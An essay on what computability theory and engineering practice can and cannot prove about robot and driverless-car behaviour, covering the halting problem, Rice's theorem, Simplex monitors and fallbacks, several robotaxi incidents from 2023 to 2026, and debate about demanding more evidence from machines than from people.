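A program halts if it eventually finishes. The halting problem is to find one method that can correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. No such method exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

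Running a program and waiting can confirm that it halts, but can never confirm that it won't, because a program still running after a year might halt tomorrow.

The proof that every other method fails too is short:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program *H* that always gives the right answer, "halts" or "runs for ever", for any program and input.
2. Use *H* to write another program, *D*. It takes the text of a program *P* and uses *H* to find out what *P* does when its input is its own text. If the answer is "halts", *D* enters an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", *D* stops.
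3. Now run *D* on its own text. If *H* gives "halts" for this case, *D* loops for ever. If *H* gives "runs for ever", *D* halts. *H* is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

### Rice's theorem

In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no method can answer such a question correctly for all programs, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written. For example, a checker can always determine whether a machine's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

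Suppose a checker could tell, for any robot program, whether the robot will ever fire its weapon. We could give it a program that first simulates another program *P*, with the weapon disconnected, and fires once the simulation ends. This robot fires if and only if *P* halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that duties are even harder to check than prohibitions. If a program breaks a rule never to fire, anyone who watches for long enough will see it. But if the rule is to help everyone eventually, no amount of watching can confirm that a program breaks it, because help may still come. The duty becomes checkable if it has a deadline, such as ten seconds, and covers a limited number of cases.

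*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that teachers ask students which products make claims that would require a method that works on any program. A tool that promises to certify any robot software would be an example. Mobileye's proof about following distance covers only a single braking rule, so it doesn't require such a method.

### Four dilemmas on a railway

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, applied these ideas to robots that have to act morally. They built up to their main argument through four versions of the trolley problem:

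1. **No right choice.** A trolley is rolling towards playing children, and you can only divert it towards workers, who would be severely injured.
2. **An undetermined future.** The points are set safely, but a known villain is about to switch them towards the workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. She is just having a change of heart, so the shot would injure her for nothing.
3. **Missing information.** She is already pulling the lever, but rust has jammed the points. You don't know this, so you may shoot her needlessly.
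4. **Full information and no chance.** The villain, apparently reformed, has built an automatic control for the points and hands over its source code. A robot has to keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and must otherwise release her.

The first three cases are as hard for people as for robots. In the fourth, the code fully determines the right answer, but no program can find that answer in every case of this kind.

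An engineer might object that railway software has to respond quickly, so nobody needs to worry about it running for ever. Englert and colleagues therefore have the villain promise that her software runs in linear time, meaning that for some number *c*, an input of length *n* never takes more than *cn + c* steps.

### Why the promise of speed doesn't help

By their Proposition 10, no algorithm can always decide, even with this promise, whether any input will make a program execute a given instruction. In the story, that instruction would be the one that sends a train towards the workers.

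The proof turns every case of the halting problem into a question about railway software. Take any program *B* and any input *y*, and write a control program *A* that works like this:

1. *A* stores *B* and *y*, and receives a string of signals of length *n*.
2. It simulates the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*.
3. If *B* halts within those steps, *A* executes the dangerous instruction. Otherwise it stops harmlessly.

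*A* always finishes quickly, because it simulates only as many steps as there are signals. If *B* halts after 5,000 steps, any string of at least 5,000 signals sends the train towards the workers, but if *B* never halts, no string does. A method that could always determine whether *A* is dangerous would therefore solve the halting problem.

The robot guard must fail on some software, either by giving the wrong answer or by never answering. If it never answers, an innocent engineer could stay in custody forever. Englert and colleagues also describe a military version, in which drones inspect the autopilots of suspicious cars and use deadly force if the software is malicious.

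### What the theorem says about one robot

The robot in the railway story has to judge any software a stranger brings, but few robots have this task. A car, for example, can decide whether to brake without analysing the source code of the car in front.

Englert and colleagues also apply the argument to the robot itself, and suggest that its moral behaviour may be hard to predict or verify. The theorem is much less of an obstacle here, because it shows only that no single method works for every possible robot program. Engineers usually need to check just one program, and they can write it so that it is easy to check. Arkin's ethical governor, for instance, could go through a fixed list of prohibitions and a limited number of weapon settings and then stop, and Proposition 10 does not rule out a proof that it does so.

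There can still be a single program that nobody is able to check at present. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, says that no such number exists. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, but nobody can certify this today. A robot's braking software does not require such a search, and a regulator could reject a program that contained one.

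Englert and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind, under which producers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Finding a proof may take for ever, but that task would fall to the producer, in this case the villain. The railway guard would only have to check the finished proof, which is a mechanical task that always ends. If it accepted only software with a valid proof, it would never install a malicious control, provided that the specification was right.

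This rule excludes some safe programs because nobody has proved them safe. Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that never approves an unsafe program must miss infinitely many safe ones, and simple checkers can miss a large share. In one test on tiny model programs, the checker approved only those that did not contain the forbidden action. It accepted 72% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47% of those with five. Programmers already accept this trade-off in Linux, where the eBPF checker rejects any extension to the core of the operating system that it can't prove safe.

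Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody build autonomous weapons. They worry that a government might use the theorem to excuse a war crime as a "*provably* unavoidable exception". But that excuse would fail, because the theorem doesn't force anyone to deploy a weapon whose software nobody has managed to check.

### Whether the hard cases are rare

Englert and colleagues leave open whether the cases where a checker fails are rare and artificial. They point out that even defining a "typical" program is difficult, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion of any given kind depends on how one encodes them.

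Pérez-Acle's simulations give a partial answer. He generated 2.2 million short random programs and checked whether they performed a forbidden action. An 8-step test missed 30% of the 24-instruction programs that performed it, while a 128-step test missed none at any program length he tried. The figures exclude programs whose behaviour he could not determine, and random instructions have little in common with robot software, so the results do not estimate how often a real check would fail. They do suggest that bad behaviour in a program is rarely hidden by accident.

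The guard in the railway story has to fear a saboteur who would hide a hard case in the software on purpose. When a saboteur writes the software, a low average rate of hard cases is little comfort, and demanding proof is more useful than testing for longer.

The theorem is no reason to prefer a human guard either. Englert and colleagues say they make no claim about whether a person could always judge the software correctly. A human inspector who had to approve the Goldbach program would also be unable to judge it, and stress would be unlikely to help.

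### The claim that machines can't be moral

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a stronger conclusion from the halting problem. The argument concerns machines that learn their moral principles from examples, and goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and in time.
2. A machine makes a moral decision by calculating whether an action is right and consistent with its earlier commitments.
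3. Because of the halting problem, no other machine can guarantee beforehand that this calculation will always end.
4. Such a machine therefore can't be a moral agent.

Passamonti illustrates this with a drone on its way to destroy aircraft at a military base. Civilians gather near the target, perhaps as human shields, and the drone has to recalculate whether to strike. If that calculation never ends, the drone carries on and strikes the base without having reached a decision.

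The third step doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that no checker can work for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee about this drone. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication. A system that runs the network repeatedly may never stop, but engineers can add a counter that stops it after a set number of steps. In this respect, a learned network is easier to check than a hand-written program with open-ended loops, although Passamonti directs the argument at learned machines and leaves rule-based ones for later study.

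The drone also strikes only because its designers made striking the default. If they required a fresh permission just before weapon release, as Arkin's governor could, the drone would not fire if its calculation were unfinished. It could still decide badly, for example by calculating on time that the civilians were soldiers, but that is a problem of recognition and values, unrelated to the halting problem.

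Passamonti's standard would also exclude many people. Passamonti asserts that a human operator in doubt would always decide on something, but gives no evidence. Some drivers in the Guelph simulator crashed without any noticeable reaction, and we would normally still consider them moral agents.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI system will behave unpredictably. However, every common programming language is powerful enough to express any program, and engineers still prove useful facts about particular programs written in these languages.

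### Building only from checkable parts

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every possible AI, and propose building systems that are checkable from the start. Engineers would begin with a small set of parts proved to have a given property, and combine them only in ways proved to preserve it. For example, a network layer always finishes its calculation, and so does any finite stack of layers. Engineers could build an unlimited number of different systems this way, all with that property.

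This works well for halting but less well for avoiding collisions, because a series of individually checked turns can still end in a collision, as with the ACAS Xu networks.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter, a separate program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. The system's final output then always passes the check, whatever the network does, as long as both the network and the filter halt. They admit that the main difficulty is writing a program that can test whether an output is acceptable. A robot also needs an acceptable action to fall back on, and a car that has stopped on a level crossing may not have one.

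Gumbau Mezquita objects that such methods settle the question only for one fixed system. If an AI can rewrite itself, a certificate for the current version doesn't cover later ones, and no general method can tell which rewrites will preserve safety. This is a serious objection to any plan to certify a self-improving AI permanently, but it matters much less for a car whose software stays fixed between releases, since engineers can check each release before they install it.

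### Why cost is the more common limit

Every real robot has a finite memory, so the halting problem in its strict form doesn't apply to it. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most *2ᵐ* states. If it receives no new input and hasn't halted after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. Inputs add branches, but a model checker can in principle search those too.

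In practice, the search soon takes too long. A computer that examines a billion states per second needs about 18 minutes to go through every state of 40 bits of memory, but 38 million years for 80 bits, only enough to store ten numbers between 0 and 255. The number of possible inputs grows just as fast. A small black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore call such checks decidable but intractable.

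Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about what any program does within *T* steps must sometimes take roughly *T* steps itself, however clever its method. A faster checker has to make mistakes or sometimes answer "don't know". The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In one example with a limit of 1,024 steps, a checker that simulated only the first 512 approved such a program, which then performed the forbidden action at step 515.

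For a particular robot, engineers can often do far better than this worst case. The proof about following distance needed only a little algebra because braking obeys a simple law. Without such a law, engineers tend to run out of time, as happened with Bremner and colleagues' first check of three tasks and with some of the checks on the ACAS Xu networks. All of these questions were decidable. A simplifying assumption or a faster computer can make such a check feasible, but neither would produce a method that works for all programs.

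## Situations the designers did not foresee

Even the most thorough check covers only the situations in its model. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020) argues that evidence of safety is useful only in the context for which engineers produced it. Nobody can therefore rely on a robot to keep doing its job outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to work in. Designers usually promise, at most, that it will notice the problem and switch to a fallback, such as pulling over. Robotaxis have now encountered enough fires, floods and power cuts to show how well this works.

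### Unlisted, unrecognised and conflicting cases

People call a situation unforeseen for several different reasons:

- Nobody listed the case. A giant parade balloon comes loose and rolls down the street, and no rule, test or training image covers it.
- The designers listed the case, but the robot does not recognise it. A car has a rule for fire scenes, but smoke hides the fire engine from its cameras.
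- The robot recognises the case, but two of its rules conflict. A police officer waves the car through a red light.

Engineers can rank rules beforehand to settle conflicts between them, as Dennis and colleagues did for their unmanned aircraft, and a model checker can confirm that the program follows the ranking. They can also stage smoke and measure how often a car fails to recognise it. But they can't stage the balloon if they never thought of it. As Leahy and colleagues point out, nobody can model an unknown aspect of the environment, so designers have to rely on what they expect could happen.

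All of these cases, like the pedestrian in carnival costume, can occur inside the operational design domain, so the car crosses no boundary that would trigger its fallback.

### The engineering answer

Designers can't write a rule for a case they haven't thought of, so they try to build a general safety net. It usually works like this:

1. A detector compares the sensor data with the training data and raises an alarm if the scene looks unfamiliar.
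2. A runtime monitor checks a few stated conditions, such as whether the car can still stop in time, and overrules the complex driving software when one of them fails.
3. A simple fallback program takes over and brings the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually parked at the roadside or stopped in its lane.
4. A person in a remote office looks at the camera images and advises the car how to go on.

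The monitor and the fallback come from a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a backup based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. In a Simplex design, the complex program may contain faults, or be a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as the simple program can always take over and keep the machine safe.

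Engineers can prove that a simple program can always keep the machine safe when it takes over from a complex one. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple program keeps the machine safe. A monitor lets the complex program continue only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is in *R*. Otherwise, the simple program takes over. A machine that is in *R* at one check is therefore still in *R* at the next, so a machine that starts in *R* never leaves it.

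Suppose a car is heading for a stationary truck at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop. The monitor checks the gap ten times a second, and the worst the complex program could do between two checks is accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The car would cover 1.5 metres in that time and then, at its higher speed, need 23.4 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over when the gap falls to about 25 metres. Mobileye's proof about following distance uses the same reasoning.

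Like the other proofs, this one doesn't help if the sensors miss the truck. Leahy and colleagues add that a monitor can't decide what to do about a problem. If it detects that the brakes no longer slow the car as quickly as they should, someone must already have chosen whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether. They consider it difficult to find the right fallback and verify it.

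### Why detecting the unfamiliar is the weak step

A detector gives each scene a score for strangeness and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score comes from the network's own confidence. The detector treats an image as familiar if the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.98, and as strange if no label gets more than 0.3. But networks can be very confident about meaningless images. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that look to people like static or abstract patterns, and a good image classifier labelled them as ordinary objects with more than 99% confidence. Newer detectors also use the activity inside the network.

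Engineers can prove a limit on any detector's false alarm rate, even if the detector is useless. Suppose they score 999 ordinary scenes and set the detector to raise an alarm only when a new scene scores higher than all of them. If the new scene is another ordinary one from the same streets, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is 1 in 1,000.

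No similar proof exists for misses, because it would require a representative sample of scenes that nobody foresaw. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that without some restriction on what the unfamiliar data can look like, no learning method is guaranteed to detect it well. One obstacle is that unfamiliar data can overlap with familiar data. A flooded road can look much like a wet one, and if a detector gives both the same score, no threshold can separate them.

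How well detectors recognize unfamiliar images depends on how much those images differ from the training data. In 2024 Kai Xu and colleagues presented SCALE, a detector they tested on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, SCALE missed roughly 17% of images that were very unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures, and roughly 60% of those that resembled the training data but belonged to none of its categories.

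Detectors built for roads do better at a narrower task. Anja Delić and colleagues reported in the same year that when their detector caught 95% of the pixels belonging to strange objects, such as animals on the road, it wrongly flagged about 2% of the other pixels, or roughly 40,000 in a two-megapixel image. Smoke and floodwater lack the clear outline of an animal, so these results may not carry over to them.

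Because strange scenes are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones. If a car meets one strange scene every 100 hours, and its detector checks one scene a second with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector will raise about 360 false alarms in that time and at most one true one. A car that stopped for each alarm would stop about every 17 minutes. The company will want to raise the alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more of the scenes it was built to catch.

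Engineers can therefore often establish what a robot will do once its fallback has started, but they have much less evidence that the fallback will start when it should.

### Help from a remote office

The remote helper is a person who may be under time pressure, so nobody can prove how they will act. Companies can measure helpers' delays, staffing and mistakes, but they publish little about them. All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to say how often their cars need help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Helpers mostly give advice and don't steer, though Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

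The average one-way delay between a car and a remote helper ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave a figure. Waymo's is about 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car covers 7 metres while a signal travels to a helper abroad and back, not counting the time the helper needs to think. Remote help is therefore too slow when a child steps into the road, but it can help a car that has already stopped or can safely wait.

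If the connection fails, several companies have their cars pull over and wait until the connection returns. The senator's staff object that a car that requested help may be unable to find a safe place to stop without that help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers worldwide were on duty at any time in February. The company recalled 3,791 cars that spring, so if all of them had been on the road, each helper would have had about 54 cars to look after. Seventy helpers are plenty if cars seldom need help and need it at different times.

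### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A fallback can also injure people. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

The engineer Philip Koopman examined the case in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car was manoeuvring to reach a minimal risk condition, which is meant to make everyone safer after a collision, but it had not detected the woman underneath it. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman adds that the software had lost track of her after the other car hit her, and that her legs were partly in view of one of the robotaxi's cameras.

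Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with a bumper, since a car standing in traffic may cause another crash, but it was about the worst thing the car could do after hitting a person. The fallback had to recognise what had just happened to choose correctly between staying and moving, and recognition was also the weak step in the rest of the car. A proof that the manoeuvre avoids every object the car is tracking would still have held, because the car was no longer tracking the person it had hit.

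Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update to help them determine whether to stay put or move out of traffic after a crash (Anchorage Daily News, *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged*, 2023). Koopman thinks a more cautious rule would have prevented the dragging, such as one requiring a car that has hit a pedestrian to wait for a remote person's confirmation before moving. Such a rule also has drawbacks, as events in San Francisco showed two years later.

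### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's designers had foreseen dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a request to a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts.

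This time too many cars requested help at once. Suppose 20 helpers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If cars send 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. A car that waits at a junction also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from that day. He thought such a jam would be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent of the rest.

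The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. This is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts the local fleet at 800 to 1,000. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, refers to nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

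The cars had recognised the dark traffic signals and had a rule for them, but the remote help failed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction helps to find the cause, but it made no difference to the patient waiting for the ambulance. A proof about the driving software would not have covered the staffing of the remote-help office.

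Waymo eventually suspended its service that evening. It has since changed the software so that it can notify the whole fleet of a power cut, after which the cars cross junctions with failed traffic lights without asking for advice. This removes the bottleneck for power cuts, but it will not help with another event that makes hundreds of cars ask for advice at once, such as an earthquake that leaves rubble on the roads. The company would not disclose how many helpers it has for each car, so the city can't judge how many requests the company could handle.

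### Water and smoke

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to the company's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that a flood swept a Waymo car, apparently the same one, into a creek in San Antonio.

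The detector worked, but the car then responded wrongly. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, and stopping on a fast road can also be dangerous, so the designers had to decide how strong the evidence of deep water must be before the car stops. They evidently required too much evidence on faster roads.

Waymo shrank the operational design domain the same day, changing its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads that might flood. A month later, on 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. According to The Next Web, the weather rules relied partly on official alerts, and the water had risen before the National Weather Service issued any. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta and three Texas cities, having already stopped in San Antonio in April. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

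Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a problem with detection. On 20 June 2026 one of its cars, also empty, drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote helper then guided it out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox concedes that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company installed an update, which it described as an improvement to an existing ability, on all 105 of its cars by 15 July. The designers had therefore foreseen smoke, but the car failed to recognise it.

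The fallback and the remote help worked reasonably well in this case, and nobody was hurt. But the car started braking only after it had entered the scene, where firefighters might have been walking in the smoke.

Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but it had so few cars that this is weak evidence of how often the fault would have mattered in a larger fleet.

### The stalled cars in Wuhan

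On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The emergency buttons in the cars failed and the customer service lines were busy. Police knew of no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit.

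The police blamed a "system failure" and were still looking for its cause the next day, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026). Other explanations come from weaker sources. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed the network, and that unnamed people in the industry said a built-in safety response may have stopped the cars. If both are right, the cars lost their connection and the fallback stopped them as designed, in a hundred places where a stopped car is dangerous. No official finding seems to have followed, so outsiders can't tell which part failed or whether Baidu has repaired it.

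The Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars a few weeks later. This kept the fleets from growing but did not affect the cars already on the road.

### The warning about emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 the head of the US road-safety agency, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes a pattern of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, cones and flashing lights. Gioino reports, for example, that a Waymo car drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta in February, and that another blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting in March.

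Morrison rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He is surely right, since American fire departments attend more than a million fires a year, and any designer can foresee an encounter with a fire engine. The failures he describes came from poor recognition or from a rule that was wrong for the situation, and companies can stage most of them on a test track.

Emergency scenes also show why stopping does not work as a universal fallback. When a car's software cannot determine what to do, stopping is usually safest for the passengers, but it does harm if the car blocks an ambulance. To avoid this, the simple program would have to recognise the ambulance and find a way out of its path, which would make the program too complex to verify easily.

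The letter did not order any particular repair. The agency called the companies to meetings by the end of the month, where they are to present their solutions. It is also working on federal performance standards.

### A thousand identical cars

In both San Francisco and Wuhan, several robotaxis got into difficulty at the same time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw or condition makes many machines fail at once.

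If 1,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of failing to cope on a given evening, independently of one another, ten will fail on average. About 95% of the time the number will be between 4 and 16, and the chance that nobody fails is less than 1 in 20,000. If 1,000 identical self-driving cars replace them and all meet the same condition, either all of them cope or all of them fail. With the same average of ten failures per evening, all 1,000 cars fail on one evening in 100 and none fails on the other 99.

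Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. For *n* cars that each fail with probability *p*, the typical variation around the average is

*√( np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two cars. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For the thousand cars, the variation is about 3 when *ρ* is 0 and about 100 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 already raises it to about 32, ten times as much as for independent drivers.

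A city with enough tow trucks for twenty cars can cope with ten failures every evening, but not with a thousand on one evening, even if the yearly total is the same. Waymo's average crash rate is much better than that of human drivers, but an average would not show whether failures are spread out or happen together.

Cars on different streets encounter different conditions, so their failures are not perfectly correlated. Some Waymo cars stalled on the same day that others crossed thousands of dark traffic signals without trouble. But the cars share a remote office, a mobile network and a set of maps, and a problem with any of these can make cars that are miles apart fail together.

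A single cause can also make many people fail together. Black ice can catch many drivers on the same morning, and the crew of the *Vincennes* shared a false belief. But drivers differ in age, habits and tyres, so some slow down in time. Human drivers also don't stop at junctions because an office in another state is overloaded with calls.

### How people did in the same events

Robots are hard to compare with people in these events because nobody counted the human cases. If a robotaxi drives into floodwater, the company has to report it to the regulator as a defect, but a person who does the same may appear only in a police log.

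People often drive into floodwater too. More than half of the drownings in American floods happen this way, according to figures the National Weather Service uses in its safety campaigns. These drivers have usually seen the water and misjudged it, much as the car did in April. Common sense does not reliably protect people from deep water, though their mistakes don't excuse the car's.

In the power cut, people's ability to improvise was more valuable. Drivers could cross a dark junction without anyone's permission, and once jams had formed, police officers directed traffic by hand. Some drivers surely pushed in or failed to stop, but dispatchers did not have to wait on the phone for 53 minutes to get them to move their cars. Firefighters and other emergency staff moved some of the robotaxis themselves. People also put things right at the fire in June, although people had left the scene without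 cones until the Zoox car drove into it.

An incident in Austin allows a more direct comparison. Waymo had updated its software in November 2025 because its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than people. In January 2026, one of them stopped for a bus that was loading children and sent its remote helpers a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, a helper in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including several driven by people who were right next to it. No one was hurt.

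The software was right to stop the car, but a remote helper's mistaken answer led it to reverse that decision. Waymo told the senator's office in February that its cars can reject a helper's suggestion, but this one did not. The car had requested help because its software was uncertain, so the software had little basis for rejecting the answer. Remote help therefore brings human error back into the robot's decisions when the robot is least able to detect it.

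The Cruise case also began with a human driver, who hit the pedestrian first. But a person who has just run someone over and stopped will normally get out and look under the car before moving it, without a designer having to list that case for them. Some people panic or flee instead, though most drivers would know that the woman was still somewhere near the car.

### Correcting the whole fleet

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that a company needs to learn each lesson only once. Waymo put new limits on all 3,791 cars on the day of the flood, and Zoox changed its whole fleet within 25 days of the fire. The National Weather Service has been telling drivers to turn around at flooded roads for about twenty years, but many still drive into the water. If robots keep every correction and run into new kinds of trouble less and less often, they should eventually handle more unusual situations well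 than any one driver could learn to handle from experience.

The record since 2025 supports this only in part. Waymo's April restriction did not prevent the May accident in Atlanta. The update for school buses came in November, but The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) covers further cases in January. Each correction dealt with something close to the original fault, but the next event differed in an important detail, such as a flood without an alert or a wrong answer from a helper. A company can distribute a correction in a day but may need months to find out whether it is broad enough.

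An update that reaches every car at once can also give the whole fleet a new flaw. Waymo's confirmation check was a safety measure, and it did no visible harm until a third of a city lost power. Companies can reduce this risk by installing new software on a few cars first and watching them for a week or two. That will reveal a flaw that shows up in everyday traffic, but one that matters only in a power cut will go unnoticed until the next power cut, by which time the whole fleet will have it.

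## How much evidence to demand of machines and of people

A learner in Britain can get a full driving licence after a theory test and about 40 minutes on the road with an examiner, but nobody would let a company release a thousand driverless cars after a similar test. The premise about trust favours whichever agent's conduct we can establish in advance, so it matters whether we demand comparable evidence for both. If we demand too much for robots, we may keep worse human drivers on the road while we wait for proof.

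### The charge of a double standard

Philosophers have mostly argued about this in terms of transparency, meaning how far outsiders can find out the reasons for a decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument roughly as follows:

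1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision maker.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that it be more transparent.
3. The demand is therefore a mistake.

Some evidence indicates that people overestimate one another's transparency. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms, even though judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reach their decisions. According to Young (2022), the researchers attribute this to our mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

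Hill still rejects the argument. He thinks AI is worrying because it is opaque in a very different way from people, whether or not it is more opaque overall. A driver can't explain how she recognises a pedestrian, but we share her way of seeing and can usually guess when it will fail her. We have no similar basis for guessing when a neural network will fail. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, at least in some situations.

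Nobody can prove how a human driver will behave, so it seems unfair to require proof of how a robot will behave. This is a good objection to requiring certainty before any driverless car goes on the road, but a weaker objection to requiring more evidence than a driving test provides.

### Why a short test may be enough for a person

A 40-minute driving test by itself provides almost no evidence that a learner has a low crash rate. The test covers perhaps 13 miles. If she completes it without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, only that she crashes less than about once every four miles. The human drivers in the insurers' study crashed about once every 250,000 miles.

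Examiners can rely on a driving test because they know so much about people. Millions of drivers have passed similar tests, and their crash rates are on record. The examiner doesn't check whether a learner can tell a child from a litter bin or recognise a pedestrian in carnival costume, because anyone who has grown up among people can do both. A network might stop for every pedestrian in the test and still fail at either task.

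Drivers also have reasons to be careful when no examiner is present, since they can lose their licence, go to prison or die in a crash. These risks do not affect how a self-driving car behaves, but its maker does have something to lose. Cruise lost its California permits after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business. Punishment can make a company more careful, but the company still has to find the flaws in its cars, such as a failure to recognise smoke.

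Another defence of the double standard is that a fleet copies an error that would otherwise stay with one person. Copying can make many cars fail at once, but it doesn't make each mile more dangerous. Suppose a flaw kills one person every 100 million miles. A driver with that flaw who covers half a million miles in a lifetime will probably never kill anyone, while a fleet with it would kill about three people over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. But 542 such drivers would cover the same distance and also kill about three people.

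When a program is copied into many vehicles, the work of testing it is spread across all of them. Giving 100,000 drivers an hour each with an examiner takes 100,000 hours. A regulator could spend the same 100,000 hours testing one program that runs in 100,000 cars, which is also one hour per vehicle. A testing requirement that looks much stricter for robots than for people may therefore be no stricter per vehicle.

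These arguments justify asking for more evidence about a robot, but they don't show that it has to drive better than a person. A regulator could set the same standard of driving for both and still need far more evidence to be equally confident that the robot meets it.

### Whether predictability is always a merit

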